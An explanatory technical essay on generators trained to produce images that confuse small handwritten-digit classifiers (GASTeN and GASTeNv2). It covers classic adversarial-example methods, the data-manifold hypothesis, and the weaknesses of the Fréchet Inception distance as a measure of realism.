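# How classifier capacity affects the realism of the images that fool it, and what this says about adversarial examples

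## What does it mean to fool a classifier, and what is the data manifold?

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image to one of a fixed set of classes, such as the digits 0 to 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that training tunes on labelled examples. They are highly accurate on images like those in their training data, but researchers have known for more than a decade how to make images on which they fail. One way is to train a second network, a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and to reward it for images that a particular classifier scores halfway between two classes. *GASTeNv2*, by Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, reports that for handwritten 5s and 3s, the images made against larger classifiers were less realistic, by a standard measure, than those made against smaller ones.

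What that pattern might mean depends on a few ideas that people easily run together, beginning with what a classifier's output is.

### A small classifier, its boundary and its capacity

The digits come from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten numerals stored as 28-by-28-pixel grayscale images. Each image is a list of 784 numbers between 0 (no ink) and 1 (full ink), which can be treated as a point in 784-dimensional space. A classifier that separates 5s from 3s maps each point to a number between 0 and 1, interpreted as the probability that the image is a 5. An output of 0.97 counts as a 5 and 0.04 as a 3. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the output is 0.5. For more than two classes, *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (2024) places the boundary where the competing classes receive equal probabilities.

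The shape of the boundary depends on the classifier. Logistic regression, about the simplest there is, multiplies every pixel by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$P(\text{5} \mid x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $w$ the list of weights, $b$ a constant and $\sigma$ the squashing function. The output is 0.5 exactly where $w \cdot x + b = 0$, so the boundary is flat. A convolutional network can learn a curved one. It slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each filter. A pooling step then keeps only the strongest match in each neighbourhood, and another layer of filters processes the resulting maps.

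Teixeira and colleagues used a network with two of these blocks. The first has *nf* filters and the second has twice as many, with *nf* set to 1, 2 or 4. In a standard convolution, each filter in the second block has a separate grid of weights for each map it receives, so the second block has 2, 8 or 32 grids.

Capacity means how complex a function a classifier can represent, measured here by its number of filters or parameters. All three networks are very small. Extra capacity improved their accuracy at telling 5s from 3s somewhat, from 91.85% with one filter in the first block to 96.32% with four.

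### Three things that "fooled" can mean

A confusing image is one for which the classifier outputs 0.5, as it might for a digit whose upper stroke is midway between that of a 5 and that of a 3. In *GASTeN*, Cunha, Soares and colleagues (2023) built a generator to produce realistic images with such low-confidence outputs. They looked through the results and found that some of the images confused people too.

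It is a little odd to say that a classifier has been fooled when it outputs 0.5, because that can be the correct output. A classifier is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, and such a classifier should output 0.5 on an image that could equally well be either of two digits. Teixeira, Gomes and colleagues, in *Hubris Benchmarking with AmbiGANs*, give the example of digits that share features of an 8 and a 9. But a particular network can also output 0.5 on a perfectly clear 8 if its boundary happens to be there, and the output alone doesn't show which case it is. They therefore distinguish true ambiguity, which belongs to the image, from ambiguity that belongs to a single model. To get closer to true ambiguity, they averaged the outputs of 50 classifiers with different architectures and training data.

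A misclassified image, by contrast, has a clear true class, but the classifier assigns it to another. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, trained a logistic regression to separate 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary test digits wrong, and 99% wrong after they shifted each pixel by a quarter of its range in directions chosen from the classifier's weights. A person can still read digits altered by that much. The classifier's output for a misclassified image can be far from 0.5. A deeper network, tested on all ten digits with shifts of the same size, mislabelled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answer.

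A classifier can also be fooled by images that show no digit at all. These have no correct label, so its mistake is to be confident in any label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, started from random pixels and ran an evolutionary search, which repeatedly mutated the images and kept those that a digit classifier scored most confidently. Within 50 generations, the search had produced, for every digit, patterns that looked like static and that the network labelled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues, who call such inputs "rubbish class" examples, found that the search was unnecessary. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to an MNIST network, and for 98.35% of them it gave some digit a probability above one half. Its average confidence on those mistakes was 92.8%.

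The noise experiment also shows that a classifier with little capacity can be overconfident. Softmax regression, the many-class version of logistic regression, has very little capacity, yet it confidently labelled 59.8% of the noise images. The total $w \cdot x + b$ keeps growing as an input moves away from the boundary, so a linear model gives its most extreme outputs far from any real data. A radial basis function network also has little capacity, but it responds strongly only near particular points, and it made no such errors. The two models behave differently because of the form of their functions, which a parameter count doesn't capture.

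The experiments on classifier size in *GASTeNv2* concern confusing images, whereas most writing on adversarial examples concerns misclassified ones. A generator that aims for a score of 0.5 targets points on the decision boundary, but someone who wants a wrong answer has to cross the boundary and often ends up far past it. Evidence about one kind of image therefore needs an extra argument before it applies to the other.

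### From small perturbations to images made from scratch

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected that a network which recognises objects well would be indifferent to tiny changes in an image, since tiny changes do not turn one object into another. To test this they took an image $x$ and a wrong label $l$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would produce that label:

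$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $m$ is the number of pixels, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its legal range. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate numerical search. It worked on every image they tried, for linear digit classifiers and for a network with about a billion parameters. For one MNIST network with two hidden layers, an average distortion of 0.058 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale reduced accuracy on the training set to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left 51% of them correctly classified, so the direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

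A year later Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with a single calculation, the fast gradient sign method:

$$\eta = \epsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

$J$ measures how badly the network, with parameters $\theta$, does on image $x$ with true label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase $J$. The method keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the direction that increases $J$.

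Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such a crude step succeeds because the networks are too linear. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and an average weight of size $m$ (which earlier stood for the pixel count), the step raises the total by $\epsilon m n$. For an MNIST digit with $\epsilon = 0.25$, the increase is 196 times the average weight, though no pixel has moved by more than a quarter of its range. They argued that even a model of minimal capacity could therefore have adversarial examples if its inputs had enough dimensions. Earlier speculation had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, with overfitting as a contributing factor.

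Both methods are perturbation attacks, which make an adversarial example by applying a small, bounded change to a real input. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from this definition.

If the bound on the change is small enough, the true class cannot have changed, so nobody has to check it. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Kushman and colleagues, 2018) dropped the bound and lost that guarantee. Its motivating example was a stop sign. An attacker can put stickers on an existing sign, but can also manufacture a new one, with another font or a smaller size, that drivers recognise and a classifier does not.

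They wrote $o(x)$ for the label that people would give an image, and defined an unrestricted adversarial example as any image recognisable to people for which $o(x) \neq f(x)$. A perturbation-based example must also lie within $\epsilon$ of a correctly classified test image with the same true label, so every perturbation-based example is also an unrestricted one. The name "unrestricted" can mislead, because the image need not be close to a particular real image but must still be recognisable to people.

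To find such images, Song and colleagues first trained a generator to draw any chosen digit. They then searched its random inputs for one that produced, for example, a 4 that the target classifier mislabelled. One extra term in the search objective kept the input near a random starting point so that the images would vary, and another favoured images that a separate classifier still labelled as a 4. There was no $\epsilon$ to guarantee the true class, so they had five crowd workers label each image and took the majority vote.

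One of the classifiers that Song and colleagues attacked came with a mathematical guarantee that perturbations of up to 0.1 could fool it on at most 5.8% of digits. It misclassified all of the generated images by construction, and the workers confirmed 88.8% of them as the intended digit. The figure was only 57.3% for 1s, so the generator did not always draw the intended digit. Song and colleagues note that the guarantee still holds, because it never covered images of this kind.

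Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used evolutionary search over a generator's inputs and reached success rates of up to 35% on handwritten digits. *Deceptive Diffusion* (2025) uses diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in steps. Like the method of Song and colleagues, GASTeN does not start from a particular real image, but it trains the generator itself against the classifier and aims for an output of 0.5.

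### The data distribution and the data manifold

Almost every possible list of 784 pixel values looks like static when displayed as an image. Handwritten digits take up a tiny part of the space of all such lists, and some kinds are much more common than others. For example, upright 7s with a plain bar are common, while elaborately curled ones are rare. Real images come from a probability distribution called the data distribution, which is higher where images are more common.

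Changing the slant, stroke thickness, loop width and similar properties of one handwritten 3 can turn it into another. Each adjustment changes many pixels together, and there are far fewer adjustments than pixels. So researchers assume that real images lie on or near a curved, low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, inside the 784-dimensional space of pixel values. Similarly, latitude and longitude are enough to locate a place on the Earth's surface, although the Earth is three-dimensional. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the manifold as the set of points that a certain function can produce from a low-dimensional space of coordinates. A trained generator is an attempt to learn such a function, so researchers often use its output as a substitute for the manifold.

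Images well away from the manifold have low probability, but an image can have low probability and still lie on the manifold. For example, few people write an 8 whose lower loop has almost closed up, so that it could pass for a 9. Such an 8 has low probability, but it is real handwriting, so it lies on the manifold. An ordinary 7 with a faint checkerboard laid over it is closer, pixel by pixel, to typical data than the odd 8 is, but it lies off the manifold because no variation in handwriting would produce it. The mistake of assuming that an improbable image is off the manifold is easiest to make with confusing images, because truly ambiguous digits are genuine but, as Teixeira and colleagues note in the AmbiGANs work, underrepresented in existing datasets.

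According to the off-manifold hypothesis, adversarial examples are close to real images but lie off the data manifold, and classifiers fail on them because training has fitted the classifiers only to inputs on the manifold. Xiao and colleagues credit the idea to Szegedy and colleagues, who worded it rather differently, describing low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that the network represents, which random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. Goodfellow and colleagues came closer to the modern version. They described correct classification as confined to a thin manifold around the data, with adversarial and rubbish examples filling most of the remaining space. They also rejected the idea of pockets because they found that wrong answers persist across broad, continuous stretches of input.

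Some of the work that Xiao and colleagues list in support of the hypothesis found that adversarial examples have low probability under the data distribution, and some found that they point away from the manifold. Only the second finding matches the hypothesis. The hypothesis is also hard to test because nobody knows the true manifold, even for handwritten digits, so each experiment has to use an approximation.

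## How is a generator trained to confuse one particular classifier?

GASTeN is a modified generative adversarial network, or GAN, a design that Ian Goodfellow and a group of co-authors introduced in 2014. A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The generator $G$ turns random numbers $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image, which may be real or generated, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to separate the two kinds of image and the generator to make them harder to separate:

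$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is an average over real images $x$ and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 1. The second is an average over generated images and is highest when the discriminator scores them near 0. The discriminator's updates raise the sum, and the generator's updates lower it through the second term, the only one the generator affects.

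Early in training, the generator's images look like static, and the discriminator soon scores them all near 0. Small changes to the generator then barely move the second term. GASTeNv2 therefore uses Goodfellow's "non-saturating" variant, in which the generator minimises $-\log D(G(z))$, because this loss still responds strongly to such changes when the discriminator's score is close to 0.

### Adding the classifier

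A GAN trained on 5s and 3s mostly produces clear 5s and 3s, because those make up most of its training images. GASTeN changes this with a second stage of training. The steps below follow *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Model Performance* (de Jong, 2024), a master's thesis on tuning the method.

In the first stage, the generator and discriminator start from random weights and train as an ordinary GAN for ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The second stage lasts another forty epochs and brings in the target classifier $C$, whose own parameters stay fixed. At each step the generator produces some images, the discriminator gets an update on them, and the classifier scores them. The generator's update then comes from a loss with an extra term:

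$$L_G = L_G^{\text{GAN}} + \alpha \cdot cd(C(G(z))), \qquad cd(p) = |p - 0.5|$$

The confusion distance $cd$ is how far the classifier's output lies from 0.5. It is zero on the decision boundary and 0.5 when the classifier is certain. The classifier has to stay fixed because otherwise training could bring the output to 0.5 by making the classifier worse instead of changing the images.

The training program uses gradients, as the fast gradient sign method does, but backpropagates them through the image to the generator's parameters. It then adjusts those parameters slightly to lower the total loss. Computing the gradients requires access to the classifier's weights as well as its outputs.

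The weight $\alpha$ sets how much realism the generator can lose for a given gain in confusion. At $\alpha = 0$, the classifier has no influence and the second stage simply continues ordinary GAN training. According to Teixeira and colleagues, values of 20, 25 and 30 brought the classifier's outputs closest to 0.5 in the original GASTeN experiments, at some risk to realism.

The number of pre-training epochs determines how well the generator can produce images before the classifier is added to training. The extra term doesn't measure whether an image looks like a digit, so a generator that still produces static could satisfy it with static. Teixeira and colleagues tried 5 and 10 epochs because the earlier work had found that these values improved realism and made training failures rarer. *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity* (Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues, 2024) used 5 epochs for handwritten digits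 and 10 for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, with $\alpha = 25$ for both.

To score a trained generator, GASTeN averages the confusion distance over $N$ generated images, which gives the average confusion distance (ACD):

$$\text{ACD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |C(G(z_i)) - 0.5|$$

A lower ACD means the images are more confusing to that classifier. De Jong quotes an ACD of 0.42 for the original method on 8s and 0s. That corresponds to outputs around 0.08 or 0.92, so on average the classifier was still quite sure of those images. A low ACD does not guarantee a useful set of images. A generator that produced the same smudge ten thousand times would get a perfect ACD of 0 if the classifier's output for the smudge was 0.5.

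### The Gaussian loss

In GASTeNv2, Teixeira and colleagues make two changes to GASTeN. The first is to restore two convolutional layers. GASTeN took its networks from a standard convolutional GAN, but replaced the generator's first layer and the discriminator's last layer with linear ones, which connect every input to every output.

The second change replaces the confusion distance with a Gaussian loss:

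$$L_G = L_G^{\text{GAN}} + \alpha \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma^2 + \frac{(C(G(z)) - 0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2} \right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is a variance, unrelated to the squashing function $\sigma$ in logistic regression. The GASTeNv2 paper prints the formula without the large brackets, so $\alpha$ appears to multiply only the logarithm. The later AmbiGANs paper, by Teixeira and colleagues, includes them.

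This kind of loss is normally used for networks that predict a variance as well as a value. The logarithm penalizes large variances, so the network can't make the loss small just by predicting a huge variance. In GASTeNv2, the experimenter chooses $\sigma^2$ in advance, so the logarithm is constant and has no effect on training. The rest of the loss is the squared distance from 0.5, multiplied by $\alpha / 2\sigma^2$.

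Suppose the classifier's output for an image is 0.7. With $\alpha = 30$, the confusion-distance term is $30 \times 0.2 = 6$, and its slope with respect to the output is 30. The slope of the Gaussian term is $\alpha (C - 0.5)/\sigma^2$, which for $\alpha = 1$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.005$ comes to $0.2/0.005 = 40$. The slope measures how hard the term pushes the output towards 0.5. Under the first loss it is the same everywhere, and under the second it shrinks as the output gets closer:

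| Classifier's output | Slope, confusion distance (α = 30) | Slope, Gaussian loss (α = 1, σ² = 0.005) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 30 | 90 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 40 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.51 | 30 | 2 |

The two losses give different results if moving an image towards 0.5 makes it less realistic. Suppose the penalty for lost realism is a steady 10 per unit of output. The confusion distance has a constant slope of 30, which exceeds the penalty, so the image ends up at 0.5. The Gaussian loss flattens as the output nears 0.5, and the image stops at 0.55, where the slope has fallen to 10. If the penalty were 50, the confusion distance would leave a clear digit where it was, while the Gaussian loss would still move it to 0.75. So in this simplified picture, the confusion distance moves an image all the way to 0.5 or not at all, and the Gaussian loss moves it part of the way.

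The two losses gave similar results in the experiments. For the smallest classifier of 5s and 3s, with the restored layers, the lowest ACD was 0.083 with the confusion distance and 0.081 with the Gaussian loss. Teixeira and colleagues preferred the Gaussian loss because its variance lets the user choose how tightly the outputs should cluster around 0.5.

That reason is weaker than it looks, because with $\sigma^2$ fixed, only the ratio $\alpha/\sigma^2$ affects training, so halving the variance has the same effect as doubling $\alpha$. The loss is also lowest when every output is exactly 0.5, so it doesn't make the outputs follow a Gaussian curve. Any spread comes from the competing goal of realism. A Gaussian with a variance of 0.005 would put about 84% of outputs between 0.4 and 0.6, but for the smallest classifier, only about 66% of the generated images had outputs in that range.

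Centring the Gaussian term at 1 instead of 0.5 would make training favour images that the classifier confidently assigns to the positive class.

### Why confusion costs realism

The two goals conflict, even though some real digits are ambiguous and a generator could draw more of those. The discriminator compares whole sets of images, and a set made up mostly of ambiguous digits does not resemble the training data, however natural each digit looks.

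Suppose 2% of real images are ambiguous and 60% of generated ones are. If the discriminator sees equal numbers of real and generated images, its best estimate of the probability that an ambiguous image is real is $2/(2+60)$, or about 3%. The generator's loss for that image is $-\log 0.032 \approx 3.4$, compared with 0.7 for an image that is equally likely to be real or generated. So the loss penalizes a generator for overproducing ambiguous digits even when it draws them perfectly.

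The generator faces a second penalty when the classifier's boundary runs through places where real digits are rare or absent. Images there can look wrong individually, and the discriminator can reject them for that.

When $\alpha$ is large, an unrealistic image that confuses the classifier can have a lower total loss than a realistic one that doesn't. At $\alpha = 30$, a clear 5 with a classifier output of 0.95 adds $30 \times 0.45 = 13.5$ to the loss. An image with a classifier output of 0.5 adds nothing for that output. Even if the discriminator gives this image only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being real, that adds just 6.9, so its total loss is still lower than that of the clear 5.

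Teixeira and colleagues found the same trade-off when they compared the two sets of layers, using the confusion-distance loss for both. They measured realism by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), where a lower score is taken to mean more realistic images. For the smallest classifier of 5s and 3s, restoring the convolutional layers lowered the best ACD from 0.221 to 0.083 but raised the FID from 7.4 to 22.4.

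### Mode collapse

GANs can also fail through mode collapse, in which the generator produces nearly the same image whatever random numbers it receives. De Jong attributes it to training the generator too much without updating the discriminator. If the discriminator is updated often enough, it will learn to recognise the repeated image and score it near 0, which forces the generator to produce something different.

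The confusion term scores each image separately, so the generator can satisfy it completely by producing the same image on the boundary every time. If $\alpha$ is large, the discriminator's penalty for this repetition has relatively little weight.

Teixeira and colleagues inspected the images for collapse and found it in two of the 36 runs with the original layers. Both runs were on 7s and 1s at $\alpha = 30$, the highest value they tried. None of the 36 matching runs with the restored layers collapsed. Two collapses are weak evidence that the restored layers are more stable, though it does fit that both occurred at the largest $\alpha$. The paper also suggests that the Gaussian loss helps to avoid collapse, but the runs with the restored layers didn't collapse under the old loss either, and the Gaussian loss also scores images one at a time.

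### A compromise, and not the best one possible

GASTeN trains a generator on a weighted sum of realism and confusion, averaged over all the images it produces, and stops after a set number of epochs. Finding the most realistic confusing image would instead require maximising realism under the strict condition that $C(x) = 0.5$. GASTeN's result depends on $\alpha$, the layers, the length of pre-training and how well the two competing networks happened to train.

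Teixeira and colleagues generated 10,000 images with each set of layers and kept those for which the classifier's output was between 0.4 and 0.6. For the smallest classifier of 5s and 3s, the restored layers yielded about 6,760 such images, with an FID of 20.1, and the original layers yielded about 2,620, with an FID of 9.2. By FID, more realistic confusing images therefore existed for that classifier, but the generator with the restored layers did not produce them. Teixeira and colleagues still preferred this generator because far more of its images were near the boundary and because those images had about the same FID as its output as a whole.

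Gomes and colleagues got much worse results with GASTeN. They trained it against 15 combinations of classifier and dataset, generated 15,000 images for each, and kept only those within 0.1 of the boundary. On average, this removed 86% of the images and raised the FID by 250 points. Their least accurate classifier was also a one-filter network for 5s and 3s. The generator trained against it made images that were realistic overall but unrealistic near the boundary. In the GASTeNv2 experiments, the FID for the same type of classifier, with the original layers, only rose from 5.8 to 9.2. The training settings differed, including the length of the second stage (10 epochs against 40). So a poor FID near the boundary can depend as much on the generator's training as on where the classifier's boundary lies.

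Some of the images that Gomes and colleagues kept make sense to a person. They grouped the near-boundary images for a four-filter classifier of 7s and 1s and picked the most central image from each group. All of these images lacked part of the top of the 7, which is roughly what a person would remove to turn a 7 into a 1.

De Jong's thesis shows that changing the original settings can improve both scores at once. He searched automatically for settings whose results lie on the Pareto front, meaning that no other result beats them on both FID and ACD. For 8s and 0s, this lowered the FID from 12.71 in the original work to 10.12, and the ACD from 0.42 to 0.34.

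Teixeira and colleagues had to choose which results on the Pareto front to report. For GASTeNv2, they prioritized ACD as long as the FID stayed reasonable, and their detailed comparisons use the settings with the lowest ACD for each classifier. For AmbiGANs, they picked the lowest FID among results with an acceptable ACD.

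## How is the realism of generated images measured?

All of these comparisons use the Fréchet Inception distance, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It is a single number computed from a set of real images and a set of generated ones.

The calculation starts by passing every image through Inception-v3, a network trained to sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. It ignores the network's guess at a category and keeps the 2,048 numbers, called features, in its last pooling layer. Each set of images becomes a cloud of points in a 2,048-dimensional space. The next step is to fit a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to each cloud. This requires only the mean $\mu$ of the features and their covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each feature varies and how each pair of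 features varies together. FID is the squared distance between the two Gaussians:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\text{Tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The formula is easier to follow with one feature. Pair every point $X$ in one Gaussian with a point $Y$ in the other, so that the average squared distance between partners is as small as possible. If the means are $m_1$ and $m_2$ and the spreads (standard deviations) are $s_1$ and $s_2$, that average is

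$$\mathbb{E}[(X-Y)^2] = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,\text{Cov}(X,Y)$$

The covariance of $X$ and $Y$ is at most $s_1 s_2$, which it reaches when the points are paired in order, lowest with lowest. The smallest possible average squared difference between paired points is therefore $(m_1 - m_2)^2 + (s_1 - s_2)^2$. The trace term extends $(s_1 - s_2)^2$ to many features.

To test FID, Heusel and colleagues damaged photographs of faces with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. They also replaced a growing share of the faces with ImageNet pictures. FID rose steadily with the damage in every case.

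### Real images can score badly

Suppose the score uses one feature, which has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 across real images. If a generator produces only genuine images, but all from the middle of the range, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 0.3, its score is $(0-0)^2 + (1-0.3)^2 = 0.49$. A generator with the correct spread whose values are all 0.7 too high gets the same score.

Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, in *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, found this effect in StyleGANv2, a GAN that generates faces. One of its settings pulls the images towards an average, which gives fewer visible faults but less variety. With that setting at 0.7, the faces looked better than at the neutral value of 1, but the FID was 21.81 instead of 2.65.

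The same could happen with confusing digits. Suppose the feature separates 3s from 5s, with the 3s clustered near −1 and the 5s near 1, so that the real set again has a mean of 0 and a spread of about 1. A set of ambiguous digits clustered around 0 with a spread of 0.3 would score about 0.49, even if a person had written them all. The opposite error is also possible. A generator whose values formed one broad hump, with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, would score about 0, even though more than a third of its images would lie within 0.5 of the midpoint, where real digits are rare.

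In *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2018) objected to fitting one Gaussian to several classes, so they fitted one per class and averaged the distances. For one generator of MNIST digits, the distance was 78 for 1s and 299 for 2s, a difference that a single score doesn't show. The method doesn't solve the problem of ambiguous digits, though, because it counts each image towards a class in proportion to a classifier's probability for that class. An image halfway between 3 and 5 would count equally towards both.

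FID compares sets of images, so it does not measure how far any one image lies from the data manifold. In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) wanted to know which parts of an image affect the score. To find out, they had to add the image to 49,999 others and calculate how the FID of the whole set changed.

### Features learned from photographs

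"The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance" found that FID depends heavily on ImageNet's categories. The network computes its category scores from FID's 2,048 features in one simple transformation, and ImageNet has no category for faces. On generated faces, FID was most sensitive to areas outside the face, where the network detected things like bow ties and seat belts.

FID can improve without the images looking any better. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues generated 250,000 images and drew 50,000 from them, weighting the draw so that the features matched those of real images. Across five datasets, FID fell by between 44% and 72.5%, with no visible gain in quality. When they recalculated the distance with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, it had fallen by only 4% to 11%.

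Handwritten digits have even less in common with ImageNet's photographs than faces do. The features can be a poor fit even for subjects that ImageNet covers. Liu and colleagues gave an Inception network 5,000 bird pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and its most frequent label was "fox squirrel". They recommend using features from a network trained on the dataset in question.

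Inception also expects larger colour images, so digits need enlarging first. *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2021) summarises work by Parmar and colleagues, who found that common resizing functions introduce artefacts and that small choices like this can change scores vastly. This is a bigger problem when comparing scores between studies than within one study that uses the same code throughout.

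Inception is itself an image classifier, so adversarial perturbations can fool it and distort the FID. Alfarra and colleagues altered every ImageNet picture by at most 0.01 per pixel, too little for a person to notice, and the FID between the originals and the altered copies was 7,929. They also made images that looked like random noise but had nearly the same features as real photographs, and these had an FID of 1.05. A generator trained against one classifier might learn faint patterns that also disturb Inception, which would raise its FID without making the digits look less real. Researchers could check for this by recalculating the FID with a version of Inception trained to resist perturbations, which Alfarra and colleagues found harder to manipulate.

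### Too few images

The FID between two sets of real images should be 0, but it is higher unless the sets are very large. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared real CIFAR images with other real CIFAR images and got an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. Small samples give inaccurate means and covariances, and these errors tend to increase the FID.

Chen also adjusted 512 noise images until the mean and covariance of their features matched those of a reference set from ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 real pictures scored 58.6. Sampling error explains most of the real pictures' score, and it didn't affect the noise images because Chen had fitted them directly to the reference set. Even with larger sets, FID can't distinguish between sets of features that have the same mean and covariance. An artificial set of features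 in two clumps, with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, scored 2.00 with 25,000 images, practically the same as real data.

Chen proposes an alternative, ZID, which combines several statistical comparisons of the two sets. It gives an overall score and can also indicate whether the generated set is too narrow or too spread out. In the one-feature example, this would help distinguish the generator with a spread of 0.3 from the one whose values were 0.7 too high.

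Using equal numbers of images does not make FID comparisons safe either. Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that the average score for $N$ generated images is approximately

$$\text{FID}_N \approx \text{FID}_\infty + \frac{K}{N}$$

where $\text{FID}_\infty$ is the score for an unlimited number of images and $K$ depends on the generator. They trained two GANs of the same design separately on faces, and which of them had the better FID depended on $N$. Both were DCGANs, the design on which GASTeN is based. Repeating the measurement doesn't expose the error. Over 50 evaluations of a DCGAN with 50,000 images each, the score varied by only about 0.06 around 14.61.

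Teixeira and colleagues calculated their near-boundary scores from image sets of different sizes. With the restored layers and the original loss, the sets averaged 6,756 images for the smallest classifier, 4,777 for the middle one and 4,595 for the largest. If $K$ were the same for all three, the upward error would be about 47% larger for the largest classifier than for the smallest. With the original layers, the two larger classifiers had too few near-boundary images to score, because the calculation required at least 2,048, which is also the number of features. A covariance fitted to fewer images than features has zero variance in some directions.

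Sample size might also explain why, with the original layers, FID for the smallest classifier rose from 5.8 overall to 9.2 near the boundary. The overall score used 10,000 images and the near-boundary score only 2,620, which makes the $K/N$ term 3.8 times as large near the boundary. If that term added 1.2 points to the overall score, it would account for the whole rise. Its true size is unknown, so the rise may be real, but it is weak evidence that the near-boundary images were less realistic.

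Chong and Forsyth's remedy is to calculate FID for several values of $N$ and extrapolate to an unlimited number of images. In *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how many images different estimates need, assuming that the features are Gaussian and the real distribution is known. The worst-case error of the ordinary estimate grows with the square of the number of features, so it needs on the order of $2{,}048^2$ images, or about 4 million. On generators of ImageNet pictures, one of their corrected estimates was about as accurate with 10,000 images as Chong and Forsyth's extrapolation was with 50,000. Teixeira and colleagues generated 10,000 images, so correcting their overall scores looks feasible.

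Extrapolation works less well for very small sets of images. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) extrapolated a variant of FID from 150 medical images and closed only 36% of the gap to the full-sample score.

### A generator's output is not the data manifold

Since FID can't locate a single image relative to the data manifold, it is tempting to measure the image's distance from the output of a trained generator instead. Friedman and Weiss (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Modern GANs*, tested whether the two surfaces coincide. They took GANs with very good FIDs, including StyleGAN-XL, which scores 1.94 on ImageNet, and searched for the input whose output came closest to a given image $x$:

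$$z^* = \arg\min_z \lVert G(z) - x \rVert$$

If $x$ lies on the generator's surface, the distance remaining after the search should be close to zero. This distance was close to zero for images the GAN had generated, so the search evidently worked. It was about ten times larger for the GAN's training images. Given a photograph of a bird, the search typically returned a realistic picture of a different bird.

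The distance was also a poor guide to whether an image belonged with the training data. A GAN trained only on blue herons reproduced many sports cars about as closely as herons, and it reproduced plain single-colour images better than either. Most of the GANs were worse than random guessing at picking out images that did not belong. These GANs were large networks for colour photographs, and a small GAN may fit handwritten digits better. Even so, an experiment that uses a generator as the manifold needs evidence that real images lie close to the generator's output.

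Friedman and Weiss point out that a generator may produce far more images near one part of its surface than near another, which distance from the generator does not measure. They therefore also estimated the probability that each GAN gives to unseen real images. The GANs gave these images much lower probability than other kinds of generative model did, including some with worse FIDs.

Neural networks can often easily tell a good generator's images from real ones. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate real images from the output of diffusion models with FIDs between 1.79 and 3.11. Accuracy exceeded 98% in nine of 13 tests, and the lowest figure was 86.44%. When both sets of images came from the same generator, accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance.

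A classifier's accuracy at telling real images from generated ones gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) between their distributions. TV is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For equal numbers of real and generated images, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of $(1 + \text{TV})/2$, so an accuracy of 98% implies a TV of at least 0.96. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) uses classifiers to estimate TV for GANs trained on MNIST, one digit at a time.

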